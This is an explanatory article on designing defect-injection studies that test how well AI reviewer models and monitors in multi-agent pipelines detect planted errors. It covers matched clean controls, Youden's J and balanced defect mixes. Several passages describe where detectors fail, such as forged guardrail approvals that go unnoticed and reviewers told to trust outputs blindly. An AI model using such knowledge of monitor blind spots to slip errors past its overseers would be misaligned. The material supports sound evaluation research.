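# Designing defect-injection studies of AI pipelines with matched clean controls and pre-registered hypotheses

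## What a defect-injection study measures

In a defect-injection study, researchers plant known errors in a system and measure how often the system's own checks, or an outside monitor, detect them. Here the system is an AI pipeline, a set of components such as language models, search tools and automated reviewers that pass work to one another until they produce a finished answer or report. The study tests the detector, which may be a reviewer model inside the pipeline, a rule-based check or a separate monitor. A flag is any record the detector makes that something is wrong with a piece of work.

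A defect-injection study measures the difference between the rate at which a detector flags defective work and the rate at which it flags sound work. The study pairs each defective version with a clean version of the same task that is identical except for the planted defect. The detector judges both without being told which has the defect. The clean versions are needed because a high flag rate on defective work means little if the detector flags sound work just as often.

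### Why plant errors at all

The errors that ultimately matter are natural failures, the ones a pipeline makes without intervention, but they are hard to collect. A pipeline that gets 2% of its outputs wrong has to produce about 5,000 outputs to yield 100 failures, and someone has to check all 5,000 to find them. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on faults in the messages that AI agents send each other, adds that many such faults depend too much on timing, or are too dangerous, for researchers to wait for them on a live system.

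Natural failures are also unlabelled. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), another preprint, applies a single annotation protocol to 95 published failures of multi-agent systems to identify where the fault entered each run. Often it entered before the step that human labellers had marked as decisive, so two readings of the same run can disagree about what the error was. The annotation was AI-assisted, which adds some doubt. The fault was detected in a third of the runs, but every run in the collection was a failure, so there is no comparable figure for successful runs.

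Then there is task difficulty, which can produce the appearance of detection where there is none. Suppose a reviewer has no ability to spot errors and simply objects to half of all answers on hard tasks and a tenth of all answers on easy ones. Hard tasks also produce more wrong answers:

| | Wrong answers | Flagged | Right answers | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy tasks | 10 | 1 | 90 | 9 |
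| 100 hard tasks | 40 | 20 | 60 | 30 |
| All tasks | 50 | 21 (42%) | 150 | 39 (26%) |

Within each row, the reviewer flags right and wrong answers at the same rate. It looks mildly useful when the rows are combined, because it flags 42% of all wrong answers and 26% of all right ones.

Planting defects mostly removes these problems. Researchers can create as many defects as they need, and they know the location and type of each one because they put it there. The injector in *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) is a language model instructed to introduce an error from a named family through a minimal, fluent edit, leave unrelated content alone, and return a description of the edit. The software tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) records each injected fault's type in the run log, at the step where the fault took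 effect. Using the same task in both a defective and a clean version keeps differences in task difficulty from distorting the comparison.

### Seeded bugs, mutants and injected faults

Defect injection predates language models by half a century. In *The Psychology of Computer Programming* (1971), Gerald Weinberg proposed treating programmers' overconfidence by inserting random errors into a program, recording where they are, hiding the record from the programmer, and counting how many he finds. He took the idea from radar surveillance, where operators watched a screen for eight hours and almost never saw an unidentified aircraft. They needed some artificial aircraft to stay alert, and because the system controlled those aircraft, it could also score each operator. Schwaninger and Wales describe similar airport software that superimposes fictional threat items on real X-ray images of luggage,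 and they note that a 1964 text by Donald Broadbent on radar monitors and industrial inspectors already described the principle.

Weinberg wanted seeding to train and motivate people. Harlan Mills, at IBM, made it a way to estimate how many bugs a program still contains. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report from the Polytechnic Institute of New York, credits him with the suggestion and compares it to how biologists count wildlife by tagging some animals, releasing them, and seeing what share of the next catch carries a tag.

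The arithmetic is short. Let *S* be the number of planted bugs, *D*<sub>S</sub> the number of those that testers find, *D*<sub>N</sub> the number of natural bugs they find along the way, and *N* the unknown total of natural bugs. If both kinds are equally easy to find, then

*S* / *N* = *D*<sub>S</sub> / *D*<sub>N</sub>, and so *N* = *S* × *D*<sub>N</sub> / *D*<sub>S</sub>.

Suppose researchers plant 20 bugs, and testers find 15 of them along with 30 natural bugs. The testers caught three quarters of the planted bugs, so they presumably caught about three quarters of the natural ones too. The estimated total of natural bugs is therefore *N* = 20 × 30 / 15 = 40, which leaves about 10 still to be found.

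The estimate depends on seeded and natural bugs being equally easy to find. If testers find only half of the natural bugs, the 30 they found came from a total of 60, and 30 remain instead of 10. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, illustrates this with fish. Tagging chub lets you estimate how many chub are in a lake, but not how many trout, unless trout are just as easy to catch. Seeded faults are like the chub, and natural faults may be like the trout. The 1977 report also gives a reason to doubt the assumption, since any debugger finds some errors at once while others stay hidden for a long time.

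When counts are small, finding one more or one fewer planted bug can change the estimate substantially, even when the assumption holds. In an example adapted from the same report, a program has 80 natural bugs and 20 planted ones, and a debugger finds 25 bugs in all. If 5 of the 25 are planted, the estimate of natural bugs is 80, which is correct. If 4 are planted, the estimate rises to 105, and if 6 are, it falls to 63.

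Mutation testing asks a different question of the same material. Offutt and Untch, in *Mutation 2000*, trace it to a term paper that Richard Lipton wrote for a class in 1971, and name a paper by DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, from 1978, as the usual founding reference. Here the interest lies in the tests, and the number of bugs left in the program hardly matters. Software makes many copies of a program, each with one small fault, such as a "less than" where "less than or equal" should stand. A test "kills" such a mutant if the mutant's output differs from the original program's output. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill, leaving out those that behave exactly like the original and that no test could ever kill. That exclusion matters: in a worked example in *Fault-Based Testing*, a set of tests kills one mutant of four and scores 25%, then 33% once one of the survivors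 turns out to be equivalent to the original. (Whether mutants resemble the faults that programmers really make is a separate dispute.)

A third tradition, fault injection, comes from hardware. Engineers forced a wrong voltage onto a chip's pin or bombarded a running machine with heavy ions to see whether the system could cope. Later tools applied the idea to networks and distributed software by dropping, delaying or corrupting messages between services. Studies of AI pipelines follow fault injection in intervening where one component hands work to the next. They also borrow mutation testing's use of a single fault and its comparison with an unaltered original.

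### What changes when the components are language models

A conventional test is meant to give the same verdict every time it runs on the same program. A language model usually samples its output, so the same input can produce a correct answer in one run and a wrong one in the next. A difference between one defective run and one clean run may therefore be due to chance. *SSCBench* (2026), a preprint on fault-injection tests for agents that use tools, injects a fault into a task only when the agent has first solved the clean version. This makes it less likely that a natural failure will be mistaken for one caused by the injected fault. For the agents it runs repeatedly, it also records whether a task changes category from one repetition to the next.

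Errors can also pass through a pipeline unnoticed. Ordinary software often stops when a message arrives broken, because the message no longer fits the expected format. But a paragraph missing its key evidence is still well formed, so the next agent continues with it. Zhou and colleagues ran more than 29,000 executions across 100 tasks and injected faults such as lost, delayed or truncated messages. Of the 15,882 faults that reached their target, 80.2% ended in task failure. Among the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of a problem, and that share was 76.2% for messages that arrived with part of their content missing. Waiting for a crash would miss most of that last group, so a study needs a detector whose result it records explicitly. The final outcome can't replace that result, because 1,457 executions still succeeded after the fault had visibly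 disrupted downstream work.

The most troublesome difference from mutation testing concerns the reviewer. A language model asked to find problems in a page of prose can nearly always supply one, such as a missing caveat, a thin source or a figure with too few decimals. This problem scarcely arises in mutation testing, because the tester runs each test on the original program and checks that the output is correct before running it on the mutants. Every test used is therefore already known to raise no false alarm on the original. Nobody can certify a reviewer model this way once and for all, because its verdict may change with the wording, the task and the run. The study therefore has to measure a second quantity, the reviewer's tendency to object to sound work, using the matched clean controls.

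### A running example

One example is a pipeline that answers questions about company accounts. A retriever finds the relevant documents, an extractor takes figures from them, a calculator does the arithmetic, and a writer composes the answer. A reviewer then reads the work and either flags it or passes it.

One question is how much a firm's sales grew. The documents give 400 million for the first year and 460 million for the second, so the right answer is 15%. To make the defective version, the researchers change 460 to 640 in the extractor's output. The calculator correctly computes 60% growth from the altered figure, and the writer states that result confidently. In the clean twin, the extractor's output still reads 460. The two versions form a twin pair, and the question and documents they share are the base case.

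The imaginary study has 100 twin pairs from 100 different base cases, which gives 200 verdicts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective versions | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Clean twins | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The detection rate is the share of defective versions that the reviewer flags: 60/100 = 0.60. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean twins that it flags: 20/100 = 0.20. Discrimination, which statisticians know as Youden's index and write as *J*, is the first minus the second:

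*J* = 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40.

A reviewer that flags everything has a detection rate of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 1, so *J* = 1 − 1 = 0. A reviewer that never flags anything also scores 0 − 0 = 0, and one that flags at random scores 0 on average, whatever its probability of flagging. A perfect reviewer scores 1, and one that flags clean work more often than defective work has a negative *J*. Ranking reviewers by *J* can reverse their order by detection rate. For example, a reviewer that flags 95 defective versions and 90 clean twins has a much higher detection rate than the reviewer in the earlier example, but a lower *J*, at 0.05.

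Because the twins differ only in the defect, *J* measures how much planting the defect changes the probability of a flag, on average. In the example, the reviewer raised 60 flags on defective work, but judging by its flags on the clean twins, it would have raised about 20 of those anyway. The reviewer from the table of easy and hard tasks seemed to have some skill. But given 50 easy and 50 hard base cases, it would flag about 30 defective versions and about 30 clean twins, so *J* would be about zero.

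*J* gives a missed defect and a false alarm the same weight, which may be appropriate in a study but not in a hospital. It also doesn't measure how likely a flag is to be right. Half of the versions in the study are defective, and 60 of the reviewer's 80 flags (75%) are right. If only 2% of outputs contained such a defect and the reviewer's two rates stayed the same, it would flag 12 of the 20 defective outputs and 196 of the 980 sound ones in a set of 1,000. Only about 6% of its flags would then be right, although *J* would still be 0.40. The totals also don't show how the flags are distributed within pairs, which affects how precisely the study can estimate *J*.

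A defect-injection study follows a fixed order. Researchers first choose the defects and where in the pipeline to plant them, then build a matched clean version for each defective one and define what counts as a detection. Next they set the number of pairs and runs and pre-register the study by putting their hypotheses and analysis rules in a dated record that nobody can alter afterwards. After registering, they run the pipeline and the detector on both versions in each pair, compute the paired difference with its margin of uncertainty, and interpret the result by the registered rules, even if it is null or opposite to what they predicted. Finally, they consider how far the result applies to natural failures, which usually requires other kinds of evidence.

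## Choosing and balancing the injected defects

A detection rate is an average over the defects the researchers chose to plant. If they choose a different mix, the rate changes, even when the reviewer stays the same. Before building anything, they have to decide where in the pipeline each defect goes, what kind of error it is, how severe it is, and how many defects each run contains.

### Where to inject

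Researchers usually inject defects at a boundary between components, where a small piece of software can alter what one component passes to another without changing either component. Several preprints from 2026 organise their fault lists around these boundaries. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 fault types and injects them by rewriting prompts, rewriting an agent's output or rerouting messages. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses ten types across tool calls, model calls, guardrails (checks that block forbidden requests) and messages between agents. The list by Zhou and colleagues covers only messages, but divides their faults into 29 categories, from interference on a cable to an agent accepting an outdated belief.

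Put together, the lists give a menu like this, with examples for the pipeline that answers questions about company accounts:

| Boundary | Faults that researchers plant there | Example in the accounts pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Tool result | Error, delay, altered content, oversized response, call sent to the wrong tool | The search tool returns last year's accounts |
| Model call | Delay, network error, fabricated fact, lost conversation history | The writer's model adds an unsupported reason for the growth |
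| Message between agents | Loss, delay, duplication, missing content, outdated copy, wrong recipient | The calculator receives 640 where the extractor sent 460 |
| Stored artefact | Altered record, update that silently fails | The shared notes keep a figure that the extractor has since corrected |

The same fault can have very different effects at different boundaries. In the tests reported in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, a one-second delay to a single model call lengthened a run of ChatDev, a team of software-writing agents, by 48 seconds on average. The same delay to a message between two agents added 59 seconds. In a simple two-agent demonstration, the two delays added only 1.05 and 1.3 seconds. (ChatDev's medians were 14 and 7 seconds, so a few very slow runs must account for much of its averages.)

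Zhou and colleagues compared positions more systematically. They removed one message at a time, which was either a request for work, an observation coming back from a tool, or the evidence that a worker agent hands on for checking. They never removed the first message, because without it the agents might not start. On website administration tasks, when the agents worked in a single chain or under a supervisor, between 35% and 76% of runs still succeeded after losing an observation, but none succeeded after losing the evidence. Agents could recover from a lost observation by reading another table from the website. In the logs of 110 runs that lost an observation with one of the models, 82 runs later read another table, and 74 of those succeeded. The 28 that read no further table all failed.

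A pipeline can repair an early defect before the reviewer sees the work. If the extractor reads the accounts a second time and replaces the injected 640 with the correct 460, a reviewer that passes the result has not missed a defect. Researchers who want to measure detection should either inject the defect close to the reviewer or record what the reviewer received.

The effect of a defect also depends on how the agents are arranged. In a peer-reviewed 2025 paper, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, mistakes planted in agents' responses lowered performance by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% in two other structures. A result for "defects in messages" is therefore specific to the pipeline tested.

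Prompts need special care because changing the reviewer's own instructions changes the detector. To create a fault they call "blind trust", Jia and colleagues told a judging agent to accept another agent's output without checking it, then planted errors in that output. With GPT-5, the system solved only 6% of the tasks it had solved without the fault. With DeepSeek-V3, which had a lower success rate without the fault, it solved 71%. Jia and colleagues attribute the gap to GPT-5 following the corrupted instruction more strictly. The result is useful for understanding the effect of instructions, but it would be a poor estimate of how well either model spots errors when asked to look for them.

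### Kind and severity

The kind of error can matter more than anything else about a defect. Zhang and colleagues built the AgentChaosBench benchmark from five multi-agent applications, including an SQL assistant, a book writer and a recruitment assistant. They ran each application on five inputs under eleven conditions (ten faults and one clean), producing 275 recorded runs. They removed every sign of the injection from the records and asked five language models to rank the most likely fault types.

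The strongest model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, ranked the right fault first in 24.8% of the faulty runs, compared with about 9% for guessing. Its results varied widely by fault type. The right fault was among its top three guesses in 24 of 25 runs with a failed tool, 23 of 25 with a timeout between agents, 1 of 25 with a bypassed guardrail, and none with an oversized response that flooded the model's context. These aren't detection rates in the sense used here, because naming a fault is harder than flagging that something is wrong, but detection rates can vary by fault type in the same way.

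Zhou and colleagues found a similar divide in which failures went unnoticed. Their main experiment ran 100 tasks from five domains three times with each combination of three agent arrangements and three language models, for 2,700 runs per condition. The seven conditions were a clean one, one with a lost request, and five in which the evidence was incomplete, corrupted, outdated, late or missing. Incomplete evidence produced the most silent failures, as reported earlier. Among failures with complete detection records, 26% of those caused by corrupted evidence and 10% of those caused by outdated evidence were silent. Late or missing evidence caused no silent failures. A study of a reviewer model should therefore inject mostly content defects, since ordinary error handling already deals with much of the rest.

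Severity can mean how much damage a defect does or how hard it is to detect. A more damaging defect can be easier or harder to find. Changing 460 to 640 turns a growth rate of 15% into 60%, while changing it to 470 gives 17.5%. The larger error does more damage and probably looks odder. But if the extractor copies a competitor's sales figure, the answer may be very wrong without looking odd.

Researchers can grade a defect's difficulty by the work needed to expose it. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (Xue, 2026), a single-author preprint, uses three levels: checking one record against a rule, comparing records with each other, and recomputing a value. In the accounts pipeline, a reviewer could spot a negative sales figure from a single record, but would have to compare the extractor's output with the documents to find the altered 460, and redo the division to catch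 a calculator that returned 51%.

Researchers should assign these grades before seeing any results, but shouldn't trust them too much. Zhang and colleagues expected repeated identical tool calls to be easy to diagnose, because the repetition is visible in the record. DeepSeek-v4-pro named that fault among its top three guesses in only 2 of 25 runs. When the fault was a task sent to the wrong agent, which Zhang and colleagues had graded as moderately difficult, the model named it in 10 of 25.

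Which fault does more damage can also depend on the task. In the arrangement with a second route for the evidence, Zhou and colleagues found that corrupted messages ruined 99.6% of shopping tasks and 3.1% of software repair tasks, while incomplete messages ruined 53% of shopping tasks and all of the repair tasks.

### One defect or several per run

Defects planted in the same run can affect each other's chances of detection, so planting three in every run may not give three times the data. Xue shows this with matched triplets, in which each of 100 source cases came in three versions, with no defect, one defect and two defects. Two language models each audited all 300 versions, which gave 600 responses. The cases were records of automated share trading and logs of an agent using software tools, and the prompt said that a record might contain zero, one or several defects.

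In one trading case, one rule caps any single holding at 35% of the portfolio, and a second rule requires a record whenever the risk check changes a request. In the one-defect version, the trading model requests 56% and the risk check approves 56%, which breaks the cap. The two-defect version changes only the request field, to 28%. The 56% approval still breaks the cap, and it now also differs from the request with no record of why.

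Adding a second defect made the auditors less likely to report the original one. Across the three groups of cases, deepseek-v4-pro reported the original defect in 92 of 100 one-defect versions and 81 of 100 two-defect versions, while glm-5 reported it in 78 and 37. Xue analysed each auditor separately on each group and found a fall in five of the six combinations. Three of these falls were statistically significant after correction for six comparisons. The two defects were always close together and involved linked fields, so unrelated defects in distant components might interfere less.

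The defect-free versions changed the comparison between the two auditors. On the two-defect versions, deepseek-v4-pro named both defects in 78 of 100 cases and glm-5 in 23. But deepseek-v4-pro also reported at least one problem in 98 of the 100 defect-free versions, against 45 for glm-5. If any reported problem counts as a flag, deepseek-v4-pro has a false-alarm rate of 0.98, so its *J* can't exceed 0.02, however many defects it catches. It reported both defects and nothing else in 21 of the two-defect cases, and glm-5 did so in 7.

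One defect per run is a sensible default because it makes it easier to trace a flag to its cause and to match each defective version with a clean control. If the researchers expect real errors to occur in groups, they can add runs with two defects and analyse them separately.

Even then, one edit may create two defects. In an earlier version of the same audit, moving one field broke a second rule, but the answer key listed only one violation, so an auditor that correctly reported the other lost marks for a false alarm. The old prompts also hinted at the number of defects by stating that exactly one record or step was faulty. For the new cases, Xue wrote two separate rule checkers and accepted a case only if the violations they found matched the answer key exactly.

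### Which defects to admit

A candidate defect belongs in the study if it takes effect, changes something that matters, passes as valid input, and leaves the detector some way to find it. A defect that fails any of these conditions can make the detector look better or worse than it is.

Researchers can check the logs to find out whether a defect took effect. Zhang and colleagues compared every faulty run with the clean run of the same input and looked for a specific sign, such as three identical tool calls or an output more than 1.3 times its usual size. The result of this check can be unclear. When they added about 15 seconds to messages between agents, the measured difference from the clean run ranged from 3 seconds faster to 26 seconds slower, because the receiving agent's own working time varied so much. When a fault didn't leave the expected sign, they repaired the injector and kept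 the case, because they reasoned that dropping such cases would bias the collection towards easy ones.

A defect matters if it makes the answer wrong or breaks a stated rule. Changing the font of a table does neither, so a reviewer is right to pass it. Suppose 10 of the 100 planted defects are harmless, and the reviewer flags 60 of the 90 real ones and 2 of the harmless ones. Its reported detection rate is 62%, but its rate for real defects is 67%. Mutation testing has the same problem with mutants that behave exactly like the original program. Harmless faults aren't rare. In 3,600 runs in which Zhou and colleagues disturbed the underlying network, 36% showed none of the symptoms they tracked at the receiving agent.

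The defect also has to pass as valid input, or the study will test the wrong component. Jia and colleagues plant some tool errors by breaking the format of a call, for instance by leaving out a bracket, and software rejects those before any reviewer sees them. For other faults they change a value but keep its type, such as replacing one search term with another. In the accounts pipeline, the calculator would accept 640 as a sales figure but would stop if given the word "lots".

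The last condition, and the easiest to overlook, is that the detector must have access to information that contradicts the defect. Zhang and colleagues attribute the near-total failure to detect bypassed guardrails to a lack of such information. A forged approval looks exactly like a genuine one to a model that doesn't know the request should have been refused, so missing these defects reflects a lack of information at least as much as a lack of skill.

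### When the evidence is available

*SSCBench* defines this condition precisely. Its agents handle retail orders and airline bookings, and its four faults move a return date, change a payment type, swap an ordered item's option, or suppress a booking change while the tool still reports success. The agent itself acts as the detector, and the researchers record whether it then relies on the false information.

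Counterevidence, in the preprint's definition, has to meet five conditions, which are easy to apply to the altered sales figure:

| Condition | What it requires | In the accounts pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The source is at least as reliable as the one carrying the error | The published accounts outrank the extractor's output |
| Entity | It concerns the same thing | The accounts belong to the same company |
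| Scope | It concerns the same state or request | They cover the same year |
| Independence | The injection hasn't altered it to match the error | The document still reads 460 |
| Sufficiency | With what the agent already knows, it is enough to contradict the error | 460 and 640 can't both be that year's sales |

A related figure isn't enough to show that a number is wrong. The previous year's 400 million makes 640 million look surprising, but companies do sometimes grow by 60%. Independent evidence is especially important when the defect goes into a stored artefact. If the researchers change 460 million to 640 million in the only copy of the accounts, no record of the correct figure remains, and a reviewer could only guess whether the new one is wrong.

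*SSCBench* includes a fault only if the researchers can demonstrate at least one permitted sequence of steps that lets the agent see the counterevidence before it first uses the affected fact. Without looking at how the tested agents behaved, the researchers went through a fixed list of candidates until 30 cases of each fault had passed. Five agent configurations then produced 1,191 faulted runs, and the fault took effect in 1,189.

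An agent may not follow a demonstration even when one exists. The clearest figures come from the first repetition of the suppressed booking change, where the agent relied on the false report of success in 101 of 141 runs. Counterevidence appeared before the agent first used the false information in 17 of those runs, appeared too late in 27, and never appeared in 57. All 101 count as failures, but in 84 of them the agent hadn't looked in time.

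In two further checks, changing the evidence available to agents changed their behaviour. When the researchers made the stored booking agree with the false report, reliance on the fault rose from 47 of 56 runs to all 56. When they removed a cue that prompted agents to read the booking again, the number of runs with timely counterevidence fell from 54 of 115 to zero. The defect could still be found in principle, but agents needed this small interface feature to find it in practice.

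For the accounts study, this means giving the reviewer access to the original documents and logging whether it opened them. The log could then separate the 40 defective versions that the reviewer missed into those where it read the right page and still passed the answer, and those where it never opened the page. A better model might help when the reviewer read the page, while a rule that it must open every cited document would help when it didn't.

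### Three kinds of balance

With the admissible defects in hand, the researchers have to decide how many of each to use. The accounts study has five types of defect and four components to plant them in, which makes 20 combinations. Five base cases for each combination give the 100 pairs:

| | Retriever | Extractor | Calculator | Writer | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
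| Wrong year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Wrong company | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Wrong unit | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Missing item | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Pairs | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100 |

Putting equal numbers of defects in every cell separates the effect of defect type from that of component. If all the wrong units were in the calculator and all the missing items in the writer, a low detection rate for missing items might reflect a low rate for any defect in the writer. With the balanced layout, the researchers can compare 20 pairs of one type with 20 of another, both spread evenly over the components. They can't say much about a single cell, where one verdict moves the rate by 20 percentage points.

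The defect types have to be ones that can be injected into every component. Jia and colleagues could inject all 15 of their faults into MetaGPT, a team of programming agents, but only nine into the second system they tested and eight into the third, with seven common to all three. MetaGPT kept more than 93% of its successes under three message faults that couldn't be injected into the other two systems, so averaging each system's results over all the faults it could receive would have favoured MetaGPT.

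The second kind of balance is between defective and clean versions. AgentChaosBench has 250 faulty runs and 25 clean ones, because each clean run serves as the reference for ten faulty ones. A detector that always reported a fault would be right in 91% of runs. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting results for clean runs separately. The smallest model recognised 1 of the 25 as clean, and the best recognised 24. With only 25 clean runs, however, each verdict moves the false-alarm rate by four percentage points, compared with one point in the accounts study, which has 100 clean twins.

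Finally, researchers should assign defects to base cases at random. If they place defects by hand, they may put wrong units into short, simple questions, where the edit is easy to make, and missing items into long ones. Differences between defect types would then partly reflect differences between questions. To avoid this, they can shuffle the 100 base cases and assign five to each cell. If they know which questions are hard, they can shuffle and assign those separately, so that every defect type gets a similar share of them.

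Random assignment works only if every base case can take any of the 20 combinations. A question that needs no arithmetic can't carry a calculator defect, so the researchers should remove it before the draw. They could also give every input every fault, as Zhang and colleagues did, which makes the fault types exactly comparable. But this design reuses the same 25 inputs for every fault, so the results generalize less well to other inputs.

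### What imbalance does

Suppose two variants of the pipeline each face 100 defects, but from different mixes. Variant A gets mostly easy ones and variant B mostly hard ones:

| | Easy defects caught | Hard defects caught | All defects caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A | 72 of 80 (90%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 78 of 100 (78%) |
| Variant B | 19 of 20 (95%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 51 of 100 (51%) |

B catches a larger share of both easy and hard defects, yet A leads by 27 percentage points overall, an example of Simpson's paradox. Matched clean controls don't correct this. If both variants flag 20% of their clean versions, *J* is 0.58 for A and 0.31 for B, so the worse variant still scores higher. If both were tested on half easy and half hard defects, with the same detection rates within each kind, A would catch 60% and B 67.5%.

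The AgentChaosBench results show how much the mix of fault types can change a model's score. When every type was equally common, DeepSeek-v4-pro had the right fault among its top three guesses in 34% of runs. Its rate was 94% for failed tools and timeouts between agents, and 19% for the other eight types. If those two easy types had made up four fifths of the runs instead of one fifth, the model would have scored 79%.

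A balanced plan doesn't guarantee balanced data, because researchers often drop cases. Suppose both variants start with the same 40 easy and 60 hard defects and catch them at the rates in the table. A catches 36 easy and 18 hard ones, or 54%, and B catches 38 and 24, or 62%. If the researchers keep a pair only when the variant answers the clean version correctly, and A fails on 40 of the questions that carry hard defects, A has only 20 hard defects left. At the same catch rates, it catches 36 easy and 6 hard defects out of 60, or 70%. B loses no pairs and stays at 62%, so A now scores higher only because it answered more of the clean questions incorrectly.

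*SSCBench* uses a filter of this kind, which removed more cases for some faults than for others. For each agent, it kept between 18 and 22 of the 30 cases with a swapped item option, but at least 26 of the 30 for every other fault. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on the cases that all the agents had solved, and still found the differences in when counterevidence arrived. A less visible exclusion is in the study by Zhou and colleagues, which left out 318 of its 16,200 scheduled faults because those faults never reached their target. Excluding 2% of the faults could hardly change the overall result, but it could matter if most of the 318 came from one type of fault or one model.

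In the accounts study, the researchers can guard against this by reporting exclusions for each of the 20 cells and each variant, and by comparing variants only on base cases that remain in both. If that leaves too few cases, they can calculate a rate for each defect type and average the rates using weights fixed in advance, so that losing cases of one type doesn't reduce that type's weight.

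## Building the matched clean twin

Each of the 100 defects in the accounts study needs a clean twin. The twin has the same question, documents, instructions and settings, and the same work up to the point of injection. Any difference after that point should be due only to the defect.

### Why unrelated clean cases fail

A control set of 100 sound answers to other questions would differ from the defective answers in difficulty, length and topic, as well as in lacking the defect. All three can affect how likely a reviewer is to object, so the comparison would not isolate the effect of the defect, even though such a set would be easier to collect.

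*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), a single-author preprint, used a simulated customer-support desk where a script handles refund requests correctly and an injector makes one faulty edit to a copy of each run. One judge, a language model with 14 billion parameters, saw only the customer's request and the final reply. Four of the six fault types, such as issuing a refund without the required eligibility check, leave the reply unchanged, so this judge read the same text for the faulty run and its clean twin. It flagged 34% to 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the fault type, and flagged their clean twins just as often, so *J* was zero for all four types.

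The judge's flags depended on the kind of request. Among the clean runs, it flagged 13 of 17 full-price refunds but none of the 50 runs in which the refund window had expired, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. It flagged 33 of the 100 clean runs overall. If the comparison for the fault type with the 76% rate had used all 100, *J* would have been 0.76 − 0.33 = 0.43, even though the judge had no way of seeing the fault.

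Matching unrelated cases on a list of features controls only for those features. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether judges notice that an answer cites an internet standard that a newer one has replaced. In one type of control, the answer cites an older standard that a newer one has updated but not replaced, so the citation is still valid. They matched these controls to the faulty answers on topic, title similarity, dates and abstract length.

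The updating standards still had shorter abstracts than the replacing ones. After the runs, the researchers found a larger gap in how closely the new abstracts resembled the old ones, which they hadn't matched. Among pairs with near-identical titles, the median similarity was 0.80 for replacing standards and 0.17 for updating ones. A judge might therefore pass these controls simply because the abstracts look different, without understanding how an update differs from a replacement.

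Their other control is a much closer match. It keeps the faulty answer word for word and moves the date in the question to before the replacement existed, which makes the same citation correct. In a pilot, this control showed that one model flagged almost every old citation, whatever the date in the question.

### From base case to pair

The researchers begin by freezing the base case, saving the question, the documents, the prompts, the model versions and every intermediate output from a run they have checked. The check has to cover the intermediate steps as well as the final answer, because the pipeline may have reached a correct answer through faulty steps. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, injected errors into runs of agents that work with electronic health records. A run could serve as a clean parent only if it passed both the benchmark's own grader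 and a stricter checker that examined each step. The stricter checker was necessary because the grader accepted all 38 runs from which Ghafouri had deleted a required laboratory check.

Researchers next copy the base case and change one thing. Later steps have to reflect the change, or the defective version will contain a contradiction that a real error wouldn't produce. Ghafouri sent edited queries to a fresh copy of the records server to get genuine responses, and updated the final answer wherever it mentioned the altered value. Mohammadi also replayed the edited calls but kept the original reply to the customer. As a result, in 75 of the 300 faulty runs, the reply stated the authorised refund although the agent had paid out the full order total. A judge that read the steps could catch this mismatch without noticing the fault. When a language model rather than the script ran the support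 desk, all 20 of its refund replies stated the amount it had refunded.

A file comparison can then confirm that nothing else differs. In the accounts study, it should show one altered figure in the extractor's output and no change before it. The researchers also read the later differences to check whether each one follows from the altered figure.

The researchers then hide the labels by replacing file names such as "q17_injected" with random codes and keeping the key where neither the reviewer nor the people scoring the flags can open it.

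Finally, the reviewer judges each version in a separate call. If both versions were in one prompt, it could find the defect by comparing them, which it can't do in normal use. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) gave each twin its own call, with no memory of the other call.

The 200 calls should run in random order, in one session, on the same software. When Mohammadi repeated the reply-only test two months later on a newer version of the program that runs the model, the judge gave the same decision on only 289 of 400 runs. It flagged 23 of the 100 clean runs, down from 33. If the judge had assessed the defective versions before the update and their clean twins after it, the update alone would have raised *J* by about 0.10.

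### When the pipeline has to run again

If the reviewer only reads finished work, the researchers can save both versions and have the reviewer judge the saved text. But if they want to know how the rest of the pipeline handles a defect, they have to rerun the later components, and two runs can diverge by chance even without a defect. Suppose the reviewer flags any clean run with a probability of 0.2. It will then give different verdicts on two clean runs of the same question in 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of cases.

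Researchers can deal with this in three ways, which estimate slightly different things:

| Method | What the two versions share | What the difference estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Branch at the injection point | All work before the defect | The effect of the defect, given that recorded beginning |
| Rerun from the start | The question, documents and settings | The average effect over all the ways a run might begin |
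| Repeat both versions | Depends on whether the repeats branch or start again | The same effect with less noise, and how much verdicts vary by chance |

To branch a run of the accounts pipeline, the researchers save the run up to the extractor's output, make two copies, change 460 to 640 in one, and run the calculator, writer and reviewer on both. This removes chance differences before the defect but not after it. The result also depends on the saved part of the run. If the retriever happened to find an unusually clear page, the defect may be easier to detect than usual.

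Restarting both the clean twin and the defective copy from the branch point gives them the same chance of errors unrelated to the defect. Using the recorded run as the clean twin saves money because only the defective copy has to be run, but it biases the comparison if the researchers chose that run because it succeeded. Suppose the writer garbles one answer in ten, with or without the defect. The recorded run contains no garbled answer, because the researchers would have rejected it, but a tenth of the defective copies will contain one. The reviewer may flag those answers for the garbling, and the researchers will wrongly count the flags as detections of the defect.

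*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes a tool that uses a looser form of replay. It records every tool response in a clean run, then reruns the agent with those responses, altering one. The agent starts afresh, so the method fixes the other stored responses but not the agent's decisions. If the agent makes a call that isn't in the store, the call goes to the real tool, whose data may have changed since the clean run.

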